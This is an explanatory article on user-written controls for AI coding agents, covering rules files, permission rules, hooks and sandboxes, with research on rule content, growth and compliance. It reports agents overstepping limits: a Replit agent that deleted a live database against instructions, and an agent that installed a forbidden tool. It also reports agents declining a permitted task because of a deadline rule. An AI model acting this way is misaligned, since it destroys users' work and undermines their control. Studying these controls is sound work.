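# User-written hooks, rules files and deny-lists for controlling AI coding agents

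## How coding agents act, and where a user can step in

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a programming task. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Cursor are widely used examples. An agent usually works with its user's own files and accounts, so it can delete the wrong folder or release unfinished software. Many users therefore write their own controls, such as rules files, which contain instructions for the model to read, deny-lists of commands the agent may not run, and hooks, which are small scripts that check what the agent is about to do. How much protection each control gives depends mostly on where in the agent's loop it takes effect.

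### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program. A second program, the harness, does that work: it passes text to the model and carries out the actions that the model requests. Claude Code and Codex CLI are, strictly speaking, harnesses. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness goes about it:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. It holds the vendor's instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's standing instructions and the user's request.
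2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to act, such as running a certain shell command in a certain folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole of it back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. If a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The model, not the user, chooses each step, based on what the previous one returned.

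Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the user can undo those edits. It has no similar way to restore a remote database or a live website, so a control on actions that affect systems outside the user's machine has to work before the tool call runs.

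The prompt contains the user's rules along with the vendor's instructions, the contents of files and the output of commands. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and the user's standing instructions normally rank below the vendor's. When a conversation approaches the prompt's maximum length, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost as a result, and advises putting lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md.

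### Four places to step in

A user can intervene in the loop at four points, through rules files, permission rules, hooks and sandboxes. The most useful distinction among these controls is whether they are advisory or enforced. A rules file is advisory because it changes what the model reads and works only if the model follows it. Permission rules, hooks and sandboxes act on what the model has asked for, and software outside the model enforces them whether or not the model complies.

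| Control | What the user writes | Who applies it | When | Advisory or enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file | Instructions in ordinary language, in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The model | While it reads the prompt and decides what to do | Advisory |
| Permission rule | A pattern for tool calls, with the answer allow, ask or deny | The harness | After the model requests a tool call and before the call runs | Enforced |
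| Hook | A script or other check | The harness, which runs the check and acts on its answer | At fixed points in the loop, such as just before or just after a tool call | Enforced when it blocks an action, advisory when it only adds text to the prompt |
| Sandbox | Limits on files and network addresses | The operating system | While a command runs | Enforced |

The harness gives the model the text of a rules file but does not check the model's actions against the instructions.

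Each permission rule covers one narrow class of actions. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff run Codex, gives the example of a rule that lets the agent look at proposed code changes on GitHub without asking anyone. Other rules can block particular dangerous commands or hold them for approval. If no rule covers a tool call, the harness's general mode determines what happens. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before file edits and shell commands. Newer versions start interactive sessions in "auto" mode instead, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, so a user who has written no rule about an action may never be asked about it.

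Hooks allow more elaborate tests than patterns do, because a script can look up facts that a pattern cannot contain. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes them as a way to ensure that certain actions always happen, rather than relying on the model to choose them. However, a hook in Claude Code can also put a question to a language model, according to Anthropic's hooks reference. The harness still enforces the answer, but the answer is a model's judgement and may differ the next time.

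Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested a hook that stopped agents from writing down outdated package versions. The hook compared each version an agent was about to write with the latest release. If it blocked the write, the model received the hook's message in place of the normal result and could try again. Two agents were given 60 programming tasks, most of which they solved with ready-made software packages, and each task was run three times with the hook and three times without. Without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it had first tried an outdated one, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. The experiment compared the hook only with no control, so it doesn't show how well a line in a rules file would have worked. Sharma and colleagues argue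 that such a line sometimes works but is never guaranteed to.

A sandbox limits what a command can touch, regardless of what the model asked for. By default, Codex runs without network access, and on a user's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*. Codex also describes these limits in the prompt, but they hold even if the model disregards that description.

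Even an enforced control restricts the model only where the software applies it. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool. Tools that the user has added from outside programs, known as MCP servers, have to supply their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Hooks* (May 2026 version) calls the hook that runs before a tool call "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool.

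### One wish under four controls

Suppose a developer maintains a JavaScript package and wants the agent never to publish it without their approval. Publishing sends the code to a public registry, where strangers can download it immediately, and restoring saved files on the developer's machine won't undo that.

In a rules file, the developer writes that sentence verbatim, and the agent asks first for as long as the model follows it. A permission rule makes the harness stop and ask only when the model requests a command that begins with `npm publish`. A hook can check every shell command for any form of publishing the developer thought to include, and block it unless the developer has recorded an approval. A sandbox that cuts the agent's commands off from the registry prevents them all from publishing, even with approval, so the developer must either lift the limit or publish by hand.

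Each option has a drawback. The sentence in the rules file covers the most cases, since a model can apply it to a release script it has never seen or a registry the developer forgot to mention, but nothing forces the model to follow it. The permission rule and the hook are enforced, but only for the cases someone foresaw. The sandbox doesn't require anyone to predict specific commands, but it can't distinguish releases the developer has approved from those the developer hasn't. It may also interfere with ordinary work, because downloading packages often requires access to the same registry. For an action this hard to reverse, it makes sense to state the general intent in the rules file and add at least one enforced control for the cases that matter most.

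### From Git's hooks to the agent's

Git, the program most developers use to record the history of their code, let users block actions with their own scripts long before coding agents existed. If a user puts a script named "pre-commit" in the right folder, Git runs it before each commit (a saved step in the history) and cancels the commit if the script reports a failure. Developers use this to catch badly formatted code or a password left in a file. The script can block an agent's commit as well as a person's. But such scripts run only during Git's own operations, and an agent can do a great deal of damage between two commits. Agent hooks apply the same kind of check to tool calls.

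The three kinds of enforced control in Claude Code reached users within about six months in 2025, starting with permission rules. According to Anthropic's changelog, teams could save shared permission rules in a project's settings file from April 17. Hooks followed on June 30, in version 1.0.38, and Anthropic thanked users for their input in a public thread on the product's issue tracker. Within a month, it added hooks that run when the user submits a request or a session starts, and it let hooks pass a decision on to the user. A sandbox for shell commands on Linux and Mac arrived on October 20.

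Codex got hooks later, with a first experimental version on March 10, 2026, according to GitClear's *Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes. That version could run a script when a session started and when the agent stopped. Hooks did not yet run before each tool call, so they could not block a command. OpenAI declared hooks stable in version 0.124.0, which came out on April 23 according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (2026). By then they could also observe file edits and calls to outside tools. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) announced on May 14 that hooks were generally available on all plans.

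The two designs are very similar. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex even sets some variables under Claude's name so that existing plugins' hooks keep working. Other tools also offer hooks: OpenCode, an agent that works with models from many companies, supports them through plugins, and Docker's agent software lets users list them in an agent's configuration file.

The controls are changing from week to week. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic added a setting that, in every permission mode, stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders. On November 3, it gave developers who build on its agent software an option to block an action when their hook fails. Anyone who relies on a particular behaviour should check that the installed version has it.

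### Whose rules these are

User-written rules can belong to one person or to a team. An individual can keep rules in a personal settings folder, where they apply to every project on that machine. A team can commit its rules to a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and history, so that everyone who works on the project receives them. Codex loads hooks from both places, and neither set replaces the other.

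Hooks in a downloaded repository are scripts, often written by people the user doesn't know, that could run on the user's computer. Codex therefore skips a repository's hook until the user has reviewed and trusted that exact version, and it requires a new review after any change. An organisation's administrator can impose what OpenAI calls "admin-enforced controls that users cannot override".

The vendor shapes an agent's behavior before users write any instructions. Training sets the model's defaults, which are what it does when the user has given no instruction on a point. The vendor also adds written instructions. Codex comes with a separate set for each model, and Claude Code adds text on how to write commits, including a line that credits Claude as co-author. Anthropic tells users that if Claude follows a rule they never wrote, this added text may be the reason.

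A user can change or switch off much of that text through the settings, but can't change the model's training. If a habit comes from training, the user can only write a rule against it or add a check to block it.

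## What users write in their rules, and what that shows about model defaults

Developers have published thousands of rules files in public repositories, and several research groups have read large samples of them. Most rules have little to do with a model's habits, and users who forbid something rarely write down what prompted the rule, so a common prohibition doesn't necessarily mean that agents keep doing what it forbids.

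### Which controls projects share

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined the configuration files that public GitHub projects had for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and Codex in February 2026. The study included only projects that had at least two contributors, at least 271 commits and a start date before 2024, and it used a language model to exclude those whose README gave no clear evidence of ordinary engineering practice. Of the remaining 32,564 projects, 2,853 (about 9%) had at least one configuration file for an agent. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger collection from May, reports such files in 4,738 of 36,710 projects (about 13%).

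The February study distinguished eight mechanisms, including rules files, settings files, hooks, connections to outside tools and several ways of packaging instructions for reuse. Rules files were the most common, and 90.6% of the 2,853 repositories had at least one that the agent loads in every session, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Often this was the only mechanism the repository used.

Enforced controls were much rarer. Hooks appeared in fewer than 20% of the repositories set up for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor or Gemini. (Codex did not have hooks yet.) Settings files, where a Claude Code project keeps its permission rules, were also in fewer than 20% of Claude Code and Cursor repositories, though 62.3% of Gemini repositories had one. The share of Claude Code projects with a shared deny-list must therefore be under 20%, and it is probably much lower, because a settings file need not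 contain any deny rules. Most of the control over agents that teams share publicly is advisory, though developers can also keep deny-lists and hooks in their personal folders, which repository studies don't cover.

### What the files contain

*Agent READMEs* (2025), by Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, studied 2,303 rules files from 1,925 repositories. Two people read a random sample of 332 files and marked which of 16 topics each file covered, and a third settled disagreements. Testing came up in 75.9% of the files, coding details such as style in 70.8%, software architecture in 68.1%, and commands for building and running the software in 63.0%. Security came up in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. *Agent READMEs* concludes from these low figures that developers give agents few guardrails.

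The security label covers advice on making the software secure, such as who may access which service, so the security figure does not measure how many files restrict what the agent itself may do. The topic closest to the agent's own conduct includes the agent's role in the project and appeared in 24.1% of files. One of its examples only tells the agent that it is an expert in a web framework.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied Cursor rules files in 401 repositories, line by line. Jiang and Nam developed the categories by hand on 30 repositories, then had a Gemini model label the rest three times and took the majority vote. General programming guidelines appeared in 89% of repositories, project descriptions in 85% and project conventions in 84%. Half of the repositories had directives aimed specifically at the language model, but these made up 8% of all lines.

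Security appeared in 34% of Jiang and Nam's repositories, more than twice the share in *Agent READMEs*. Much of that gap may arise because they counted a repository if any line in any of its rules files mentioned security, and their repositories had 4.7 such files on average. Security made up 2% of lines.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed classification in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*. They took 83 projects whose descriptions said they were built with an AI code editor, and split the rules files into 7,310 separate rules. Just over half covered either writing code or workflow and project management. Rules on how the AI should behave, answer or use its tools made up 11.5%, and rules on security practices made up 4%.

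The number of rules on a subject is a poor guide to how much users care about it. Cai and colleagues also asked 99 developers how important each type of rule was to them. Rules about the overall system architecture scored highest, at 4.25 out of 5, but made up only 2.7% of the rules in the repositories. Workflow conventions were the most common type, at 9.3%, and scored in the bottom quarter for importance. They suggest that developers write rules about whatever causes visible trouble in daily work, and a file that an agent puts in the wrong folder is easier to notice and write a rule about than a design that it gradually makes worse.

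### Three kinds of rule

Rules that correct a model's behavior reveal much more about its defaults than rules that supply a fact the model could not have known or settle a question on which users disagree.

Build commands are the clearest example of a missing fact. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce a change in which a project corrected its required first step from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. Even a perfect model couldn't know from training which command this project uses. It could find out by reading the project's scripts, but the rule makes that unnecessary.

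Rules that express a taste are different, because a default that suits one user may annoy another. One team in Jiang and Nam's sample told its agent not to run "test-teardown" even after successful tests, because a developer wanted to do that by hand. Other teams would find it tiresome to clean up after every test run. A larger example is how often an agent should stop and ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, has separate entries for asking too little and asking too much. Indentation is also a matter of taste, and it would be odd to call an agent's habit wrong because a project wants something else. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that before one project wrote down that it wanted four spaces, 61% of the 342 relevant lines in its AI-written commits broke that convention.

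The remaining rules correct behaviour that most users would reject. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a developer's agents estimated several hours for mechanical tasks they could finish in minutes, so the developer wrote a rule that set one to five minutes as the normal estimate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 later did such a task without the rule, its estimate was at least double the true time in two of three runs.

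Only corrections are direct evidence of a bad default, because they are the only rules that a better default would make unnecessary for nearly everyone. Even if a vendor improved its model in every respect, users would still have to write down their build commands. If it reversed a default on a matter of taste, users who liked the old default would start writing rules, and those who disliked it would stop.

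A rough way to tell whether a rule expresses a preference or corrects a mistake is to check whether other users write the opposite rule. Some users tell agents to ask more questions and others tell them to ask fewer, but nobody asks for less accurate time estimates. The distinction isn't sharp, because a default can be a poor choice without being a mistake. If nineteen in twenty users wrote the same rule about a matter of taste, it would make sense for the vendor to change the default.

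A rule's wording often doesn't show whether it was written to correct something an agent did. One file in *Agent READMEs* gained a section headed "CRITICAL: Always Write and Run Tests". An agent may have skipped the tests, but the team may equally have had a stricter testing policy than most, or someone may have thought the rule sounded like good advice.

None of the four studies sorted rules in this way, so nobody knows what share are corrections. The closest figures come from Jiang and Nam's sample, where instructions on how the model should behave, such as checking its assumptions, made up about 2% of lines, and from Cai and colleagues, who put 5.7% of their rules under the AI's behaviour and decisions. The share of corrections could be higher than either figure, because a coding rule can be a correction too. Cai and colleagues classify "Never concatenate SQL", a rule against a well-known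 security hole in database queries, under security, although someone may have written it after an agent did exactly that.

### How corrections pile up

The usual account is that a rules file grows because users add lines to stop an agent from repeating its mistakes, and nobody ever removes those lines. In a survey by Cai and colleagues, 48% of developers said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake.

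The finding that 78% of developers have changed rules to correct AI errors comes from the same survey. The researchers emailed 2,140 people who had recently committed changes to rules files and received 99 usable answers, a response rate of under 5%. Asked what prompts them to modify existing rules, 77 of the 99 chose correcting AI errors, though they could choose more than one answer.

The repositories give a very different number from the survey. Cai and colleagues examined 1,540 changes to rules and could establish the reason for 511. Only 32 of those, or 6%, were corrections. Most changes extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background knowledge. The finding that developers correct agents by adding rules instead of editing old ones also comes from these commits, not the survey, and it rests on 22 of the 32 corrections.

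Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to memory: fixing an agent's error is frustrating, so developers remember it better than routine upkeep. That may be part of it, but the two numbers also measure different things. The survey counts people and the repository analysis counts changes, so a developer who once corrected an agent and ten times described a new module belongs to the 78% while contributing one correction in eleven changes. The repository analysis is also likely to miss corrections, because it counted only changes with an informative commit message or related changes to other files, and a line added after an irritating session may have neither. The 78% therefore shows that correcting agents is a common experience among people who maintain rules, but not that most rules are corrections.

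Rules files gain more instructions than they lose. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 changes made to rules files after the files were created. Of these, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Of the instructions that were removed, 67.2% went in commits that deleted at least three quarters of a file. Those files then began to grow again, faster than before. The two studies' results are not independent, because Chakrabarti started from the *Agent READMEs* team's list of repositories.

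Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a rule is easy, while removing one safely requires knowing why it is there. Someone who no longer knows the reason can delete the rule and see what happens, but two rules may prevent the same mistake, in which case removing either one does no harm and removing both brings the mistake back. Ruling out such overlaps means testing every combination of rules, and a file of 39 rules has about 550 billion combinations.

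The argument can be put in a formula. Let *h(a)* be the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at the next commit, when the instruction is *a* commits old. Chakrabarti writes it as

*h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)*,

where *ρ(a)* is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for the instruction, and *s(a)* is the chance that the instruction is superfluous. Suppose that *ρ(a)* shrinks by the same proportion with every commit. The chances of deletion then add up to a finite total however long one waits, so a fixed fraction of all instructions is never deleted. If developers add *A* instructions per commit and the surviving fraction is *S*, the file holds roughly *A × S × t* instructions after *t* commits, which means that it grows in a straight line without limit. Fitted to the data, the model gives the reason for a rule a half-life of 3.1 commits and a surviving fraction of 74.5%.

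The data fit this account better than the obvious alternatives. New rules are deleted more often than old ones, which is the opposite of what would happen if people deleted rules because they had gone out of date. Authors also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is consistent with the idea that people are more likely to delete a rule when they know why it was added. However, nobody observed the forgetting directly, and the repository evidence is correlational.

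Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which one language model maintained a set of instructions for another. The maintainer saw only vague complaints about failures, not the real requirements. After 51 rounds without comments, the instructions had grown to more than three times the size of the reference set. When the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction explaining which failure prompted it, the instructions were only 1.4% larger than the reference and met just as many requirements. Without comments, more capable maintainers produced more bloated files. Claude Haiku 4.5's ended at 1.7 times the reference size and Claude Opus 5's at 6.7 times. This matters because 72% of the developers in Cai and colleagues' survey generate their rules with an AI and then refine them.

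Surplus rules can do harm when agents follow them. In the tests reported in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote working code to match AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code this way.

### From a rule to a default

A researcher who found the same prohibition in several hundred public repositories could not conclude from that count alone that agents misbehave by default.

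Public repositories are an unrepresentative sample of users. Galster and colleagues included only open-source projects with a substantial history, whereas 60% of the projects Cai and colleagues studied had fewer than 50 commits and about half had a single contributor. Neither study covers company code or the rules people keep in their personal folders. Users would naturally put complaints about how an agent behaves in those personal rules, so the public files could well understate how often users correct their agents.

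Copying is probably the more serious problem. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of the lines in their sample were exact duplicates of lines elsewhere, which developers had taken from documentation, similar projects and public template collections. The share was higher among directives aimed at the model, which are the lines that bear on defaults. In Cai and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said they copy rules from other projects or templates and modify them. A prohibition that appears in hundreds of repositories may therefore reflect one template author's experience. Some rules may not reflect any human experience, because a model drafted them. *AgentTorrent* (2026), a dataset of agent configurations, includes commits that credit an agent, so researchers can use it to study how often agents help write their own rules.

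Developers can also write a rule because they fear something, not because it has happened. The developer in the earlier example who wants to approve every release may never have seen an agent publish anything. The rule makes sense even if agents almost never do so, because a release is so hard to take back. People need less experience of a problem to forbid it when the possible damage is worse, so the most alarming prohibitions are the weakest evidence of how often agents do what they forbid. The files seldom show whether a rule came from fear or experience, since only 0.9% of the instructions that Chakrabarti tracked came with a reason. Cai and colleagues' 32 corrections may also include some precautions, because the researchers treated a newly added prohibition as one sign of a correction.

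Users' rules can suggest which defaults to test, but showing that a default is bad requires removing the rule and watching the agent. Sharma and colleagues tested one default this way, the choice of outdated package versions, in their runs without the hook. A vendor learns more from those runs than from any number of rules files saying "use the latest version".

### Rules that outlast the failures behind them

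Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, an independent researcher, tried the same approach on rules that came from real mistakes. Three agent tools worked under one set of rules, making daily edits to a private repository of text files and small scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. From September 4, 2026, every agent mistake that could plausibly recur had to lead to either a written rule or an automatic check, with a note of the reason. The study covers the six weeks up to October 15.

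The logs contained 118 failures. The largest group was 48 outdated statements in the documentation, although 35 of those came from a single day when the author ran two full audits. Another 20 were wrong facts stated by an agent, and six were the destructive or risky actions that people tend to worry about. The author responded to 57 failures by correcting the document, to 38 with code or configuration, and to 23 with a written rule. Thirty-nine failures recurred after the fix, and eight did not recur for at least a week. For the other 71, the records were too sparse or too little time had passed to tell.

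The rules grew much as Chakrabarti would predict. AGENTS.md went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. The author then capped its length, and the text moved into other instruction files. Total rule text rose from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366, fell to 11,877 after manual pruning, and had risen again to 15,122 three weeks later.

To test whether the fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi picked five old failures. For each, the test used two copies of the repository as it was just before the fix, with only the fix added to one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

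| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an outdated count in the documentation | Automatic check before a commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before a commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved notes with a Git command | Hook before the tool call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
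| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The agent declined the last task, and one run of the first, because another rule in the repository required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The old copies contained deadlines that looked close by the computer's clock.

Three of the four failures that could be replayed did not happen even without the fix, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons may remain after the failures that prompted them have stopped. But the evidence for this is thin. In the cover-letter task, both copies kept a written ban on the dash and differed only in the automatic check. In the Git task, no run came close to using the destructive command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the task with the reversed decision removed a written rule and then put the agent in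 the situation the rule was for. Even there, three clean runs don't prove much, because a failure that occurs in one run in three would be absent from three runs in a row about 30% of the time.

The replays also can't show that a newer model's defaults had improved, because the original mistakes happened with Claude Opus models and in Google's Antigravity, while the replays used Claude Sonnet. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated two of the tasks on older Sonnet models. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 together used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. The newer models may have had a better default, or they may have been better at following the written ban, which was present throughout. On time estimates, the written rule made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs both with and without it.

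If a vendor noticed a common correction and built it into the model or its standard instructions, that would be stronger evidence of a bad default. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Hassanzadeh Aliabadi traced what vendors did with users' corrections. The replays come closest to answering that question, but they don't settle it. Even a clear improvement from one model to the next would not show that users' rules caused it, because vendors also learn from their own tests and from complaints.

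Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests that users decide when to drop a rule by noting which model made it necessary and replaying the original task when a new model arrives. The 30 sessions on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in model use. Chakrabarti adds that a person should approve deletions and that safety rules should be exempt. A clean replay is a fair reason to delete a rule about punctuation, but a rule against destroying unsaved work is worth keeping even then, since it takes up only one line.

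## Rules files: how they reach the model and how far they are followed

A line in a rules file has an effect only if the harness puts it into the prompt and the model then acts on it. Harnesses reliably load a file with the right name and location. Models follow most of its instructions, but far from all. The largest loss in the experiments below came from an agent applying a rule too broadly rather than ignoring it.

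### From the file to the prompt

Each harness looks for particular file names. Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md, Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Claude Code version 2.1.92 did not read AGENTS.md by default, so a project that kept its rules there needed a line in CLAUDE.md to import them (McMillan, 2026, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*). Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, avoided the problem by saving the same text under four names.

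The rules file in the project's top folder enters the prompt when the session starts. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder enters only when the agent's work touches that subfolder, according to McMillan. This keeps the prompt short, but the model can't take the subfolder's rules into account while it is still planning the work.

The harness combines rules files from different places. Codex puts the user's personal file first, then the file from each folder on the path from the project's top folder down to the working folder, so the most specific instructions come last. Bolin gives a default limit of 32 KiB for the project files' total size. Claude Code also combines personal and project files. If a personal rule contradicts a project rule, both reach the model, and the harness does not resolve the conflict.

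A rule that should always apply belongs in a file that the harness loads automatically, because agents rarely go looking for rules. Dhuri cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents that got no reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in 12 of 347 runs. Agents can also overlook skills, which are instruction files that the model opens only when a task seems to need them. *Cortex* (2026), a study of how to test and prune agents' instructions, cites a benchmark with a growing library of skills. By the final stage, Codex and other systems built on GPT-5 used almost none of them.

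In a long conversation, a rule that the user typed into the chat may be lost when the harness summarises older material. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code rereads the top folder's CLAUDE.md from disk after summarising, but a subfolder's file returns only when the agent next reads something in that subfolder. McMillan warns that summarising may bring a rule back to the model's attention or push it out, but tested only sessions with a single request. None of the experiments in this section measured which happens more often.

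Once in the prompt, a rule competes with everything else the model reads there, and any of it may favour a different next step.

### How often models follow a rule

McMillan measured compliance with a rule that a program could check. A rules file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. The comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without a rules file, so any use of it showed that the rule had worked. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026.

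With the rule in place, the comment appeared in roughly 60% to 68% of functions, and neither the file's length nor the rule's position made a detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. Moving the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom changed the rate from 67.7% to 61.8%, a gap that chance could explain. The evidence favours no effect of file size by about ten to one, but for position, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about six points.

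The task mattered much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a single button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar, which involved about 17 functions. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Each further function came with odds of compliance 5.6% lower than the one before:

*odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ*

A model that starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) would be at about 69% ten functions later. This is an average over very uneven patterns. Compliance did not decline steadily on one large task, but on another, which called for a new dashboard, it fell in one common type of file from 98% in the first three functions to 14% near the end. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. After the first omission, the agents still added the comment to 55% of the remaining functions, so they had not simply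 forgotten the rule.

A marker comment is an artificial rule, but in *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) used rules like those in real projects, such as rules on testing, output format and code style. They gave 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules, to 12 models, ran every task three times and judged compliance with each rule separately. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that came up, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the most.

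Those figures flatter the models, because an agent can comply with a rule by doing what it would have done anyway. Huang and colleagues therefore computed a second score:

*accuracy = rules followed ÷ rules judged*

*against-prior accuracy = the same ratio, counting only rules that oppose the default*

Some labels for the models' default behaviour came from running nine models on the tasks with the rule removed, and were accepted if at least five models behaved alike. Other labels came from earlier annotation, some of unknown origin. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the default, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. The average gap was 13 points among the minority of rules that a program could check without a language model's judgement.

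The second score matters more to users, because nobody needs a rule for something the model does unprompted. It ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. The exact scores are not very reliable, because a GPT-5.2 judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, and a Claude judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. Vendors have since replaced the models used in both experiments. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because it held for every model and also when the comparison included only rules that all 12 models had faced in the same tasks.

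### When instructions conflict

Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on instruction placement. They wrote four pairs of conflicting style rules, put the two rules of each pair in different places, and then swapped them. The places were the system prompt (the developer's general instructions to the model), the project's rules file, the user's request, a tool description and a skill description. Across nine models, there were 889 runs in which the agent clearly followed one rule over the other.

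The system prompt, the rules file and the user's request came out level. Tool descriptions did worse, and skill descriptions came last. Huang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the method behind many sports rankings, which gives each place a strength *s* and sets

*P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))*.

The rules file had a strength of 0.65, the user's request 0.60, tool descriptions −0.53 and skill descriptions −1.29. At these strengths, models would follow a rules file over a skill description about 87% of the time and over the user's request about 51% of the time. Only six of the nine models showed exactly this order, and the ranking is based on only four conflicts, all about style, so it may not hold generally.

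When a rules file conflicts with a request, agents split almost evenly between the two, so a standing rule that the user has forgotten can override what the user has just asked for. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents, for example, declined a task because of a written rule about deadlines.

In the same study, the system prompt usually won direct conflicts, but when a rule didn't conflict with another, models followed 78.6% of those in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in the system prompt. Conflict and compliance therefore need to be measured separately. Different places held different rules, so these percentages don't show that moving a rule would change how often a model follows it.

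McMillan also tested a conflict, with a different result. In one group of sessions, a second file told the agent to keep such comments out of function bodies. This explicit ban had no measurable effect on compliance with the marker rule, which was 64.1% with the ban and 63.7% without it. McMillan adds that a contradiction worded more like the marker rule might have had an effect.

An agent can also follow a general instruction over a specific one. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had standing encouragement to be resourceful and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. After receiving ordinary forwarded content, it acted on the encouragement and disregarded the prohibition. The paper's explanation is that the content made the general instruction more prominent, but this is an interpretation of a single incident.

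The best-known failure of this kind happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the product would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a safeguard that does not depend on the model following an instruction.

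### Whether rules files improve the work

An agent can follow a rules file and still solve no more tasks than before. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared agents working with no file, a file the agent had generated, and a file the project's developers had written. They tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Only the lesser-known projects had developer-written files.

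Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. McMillan cites the study as evidence that such files tend to reduce success, which is more than these figures support.

Agents followed the instructions in the files, so disobedience does not explain the lack of benefit. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. With a file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more. GPT-5.2 also produced 22% more reasoning text on the popular projects when it had a generated file. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on the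 first set and 23% on the second. Many rules files contained an overview of the code, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

Other studies report conflicting results on cost. Cai and colleagues cite work by Lulla and colleagues in which rules files reduced running time and the amount of text the model processed. Dhuri found that a file added about 4% to the cost of Claude Code's work, and that a file of the same length without checkable rules added about as much. The difference probably depends on the files' instructions, because a correct build command saves the agent a search, while an instruction to run every test adds work.

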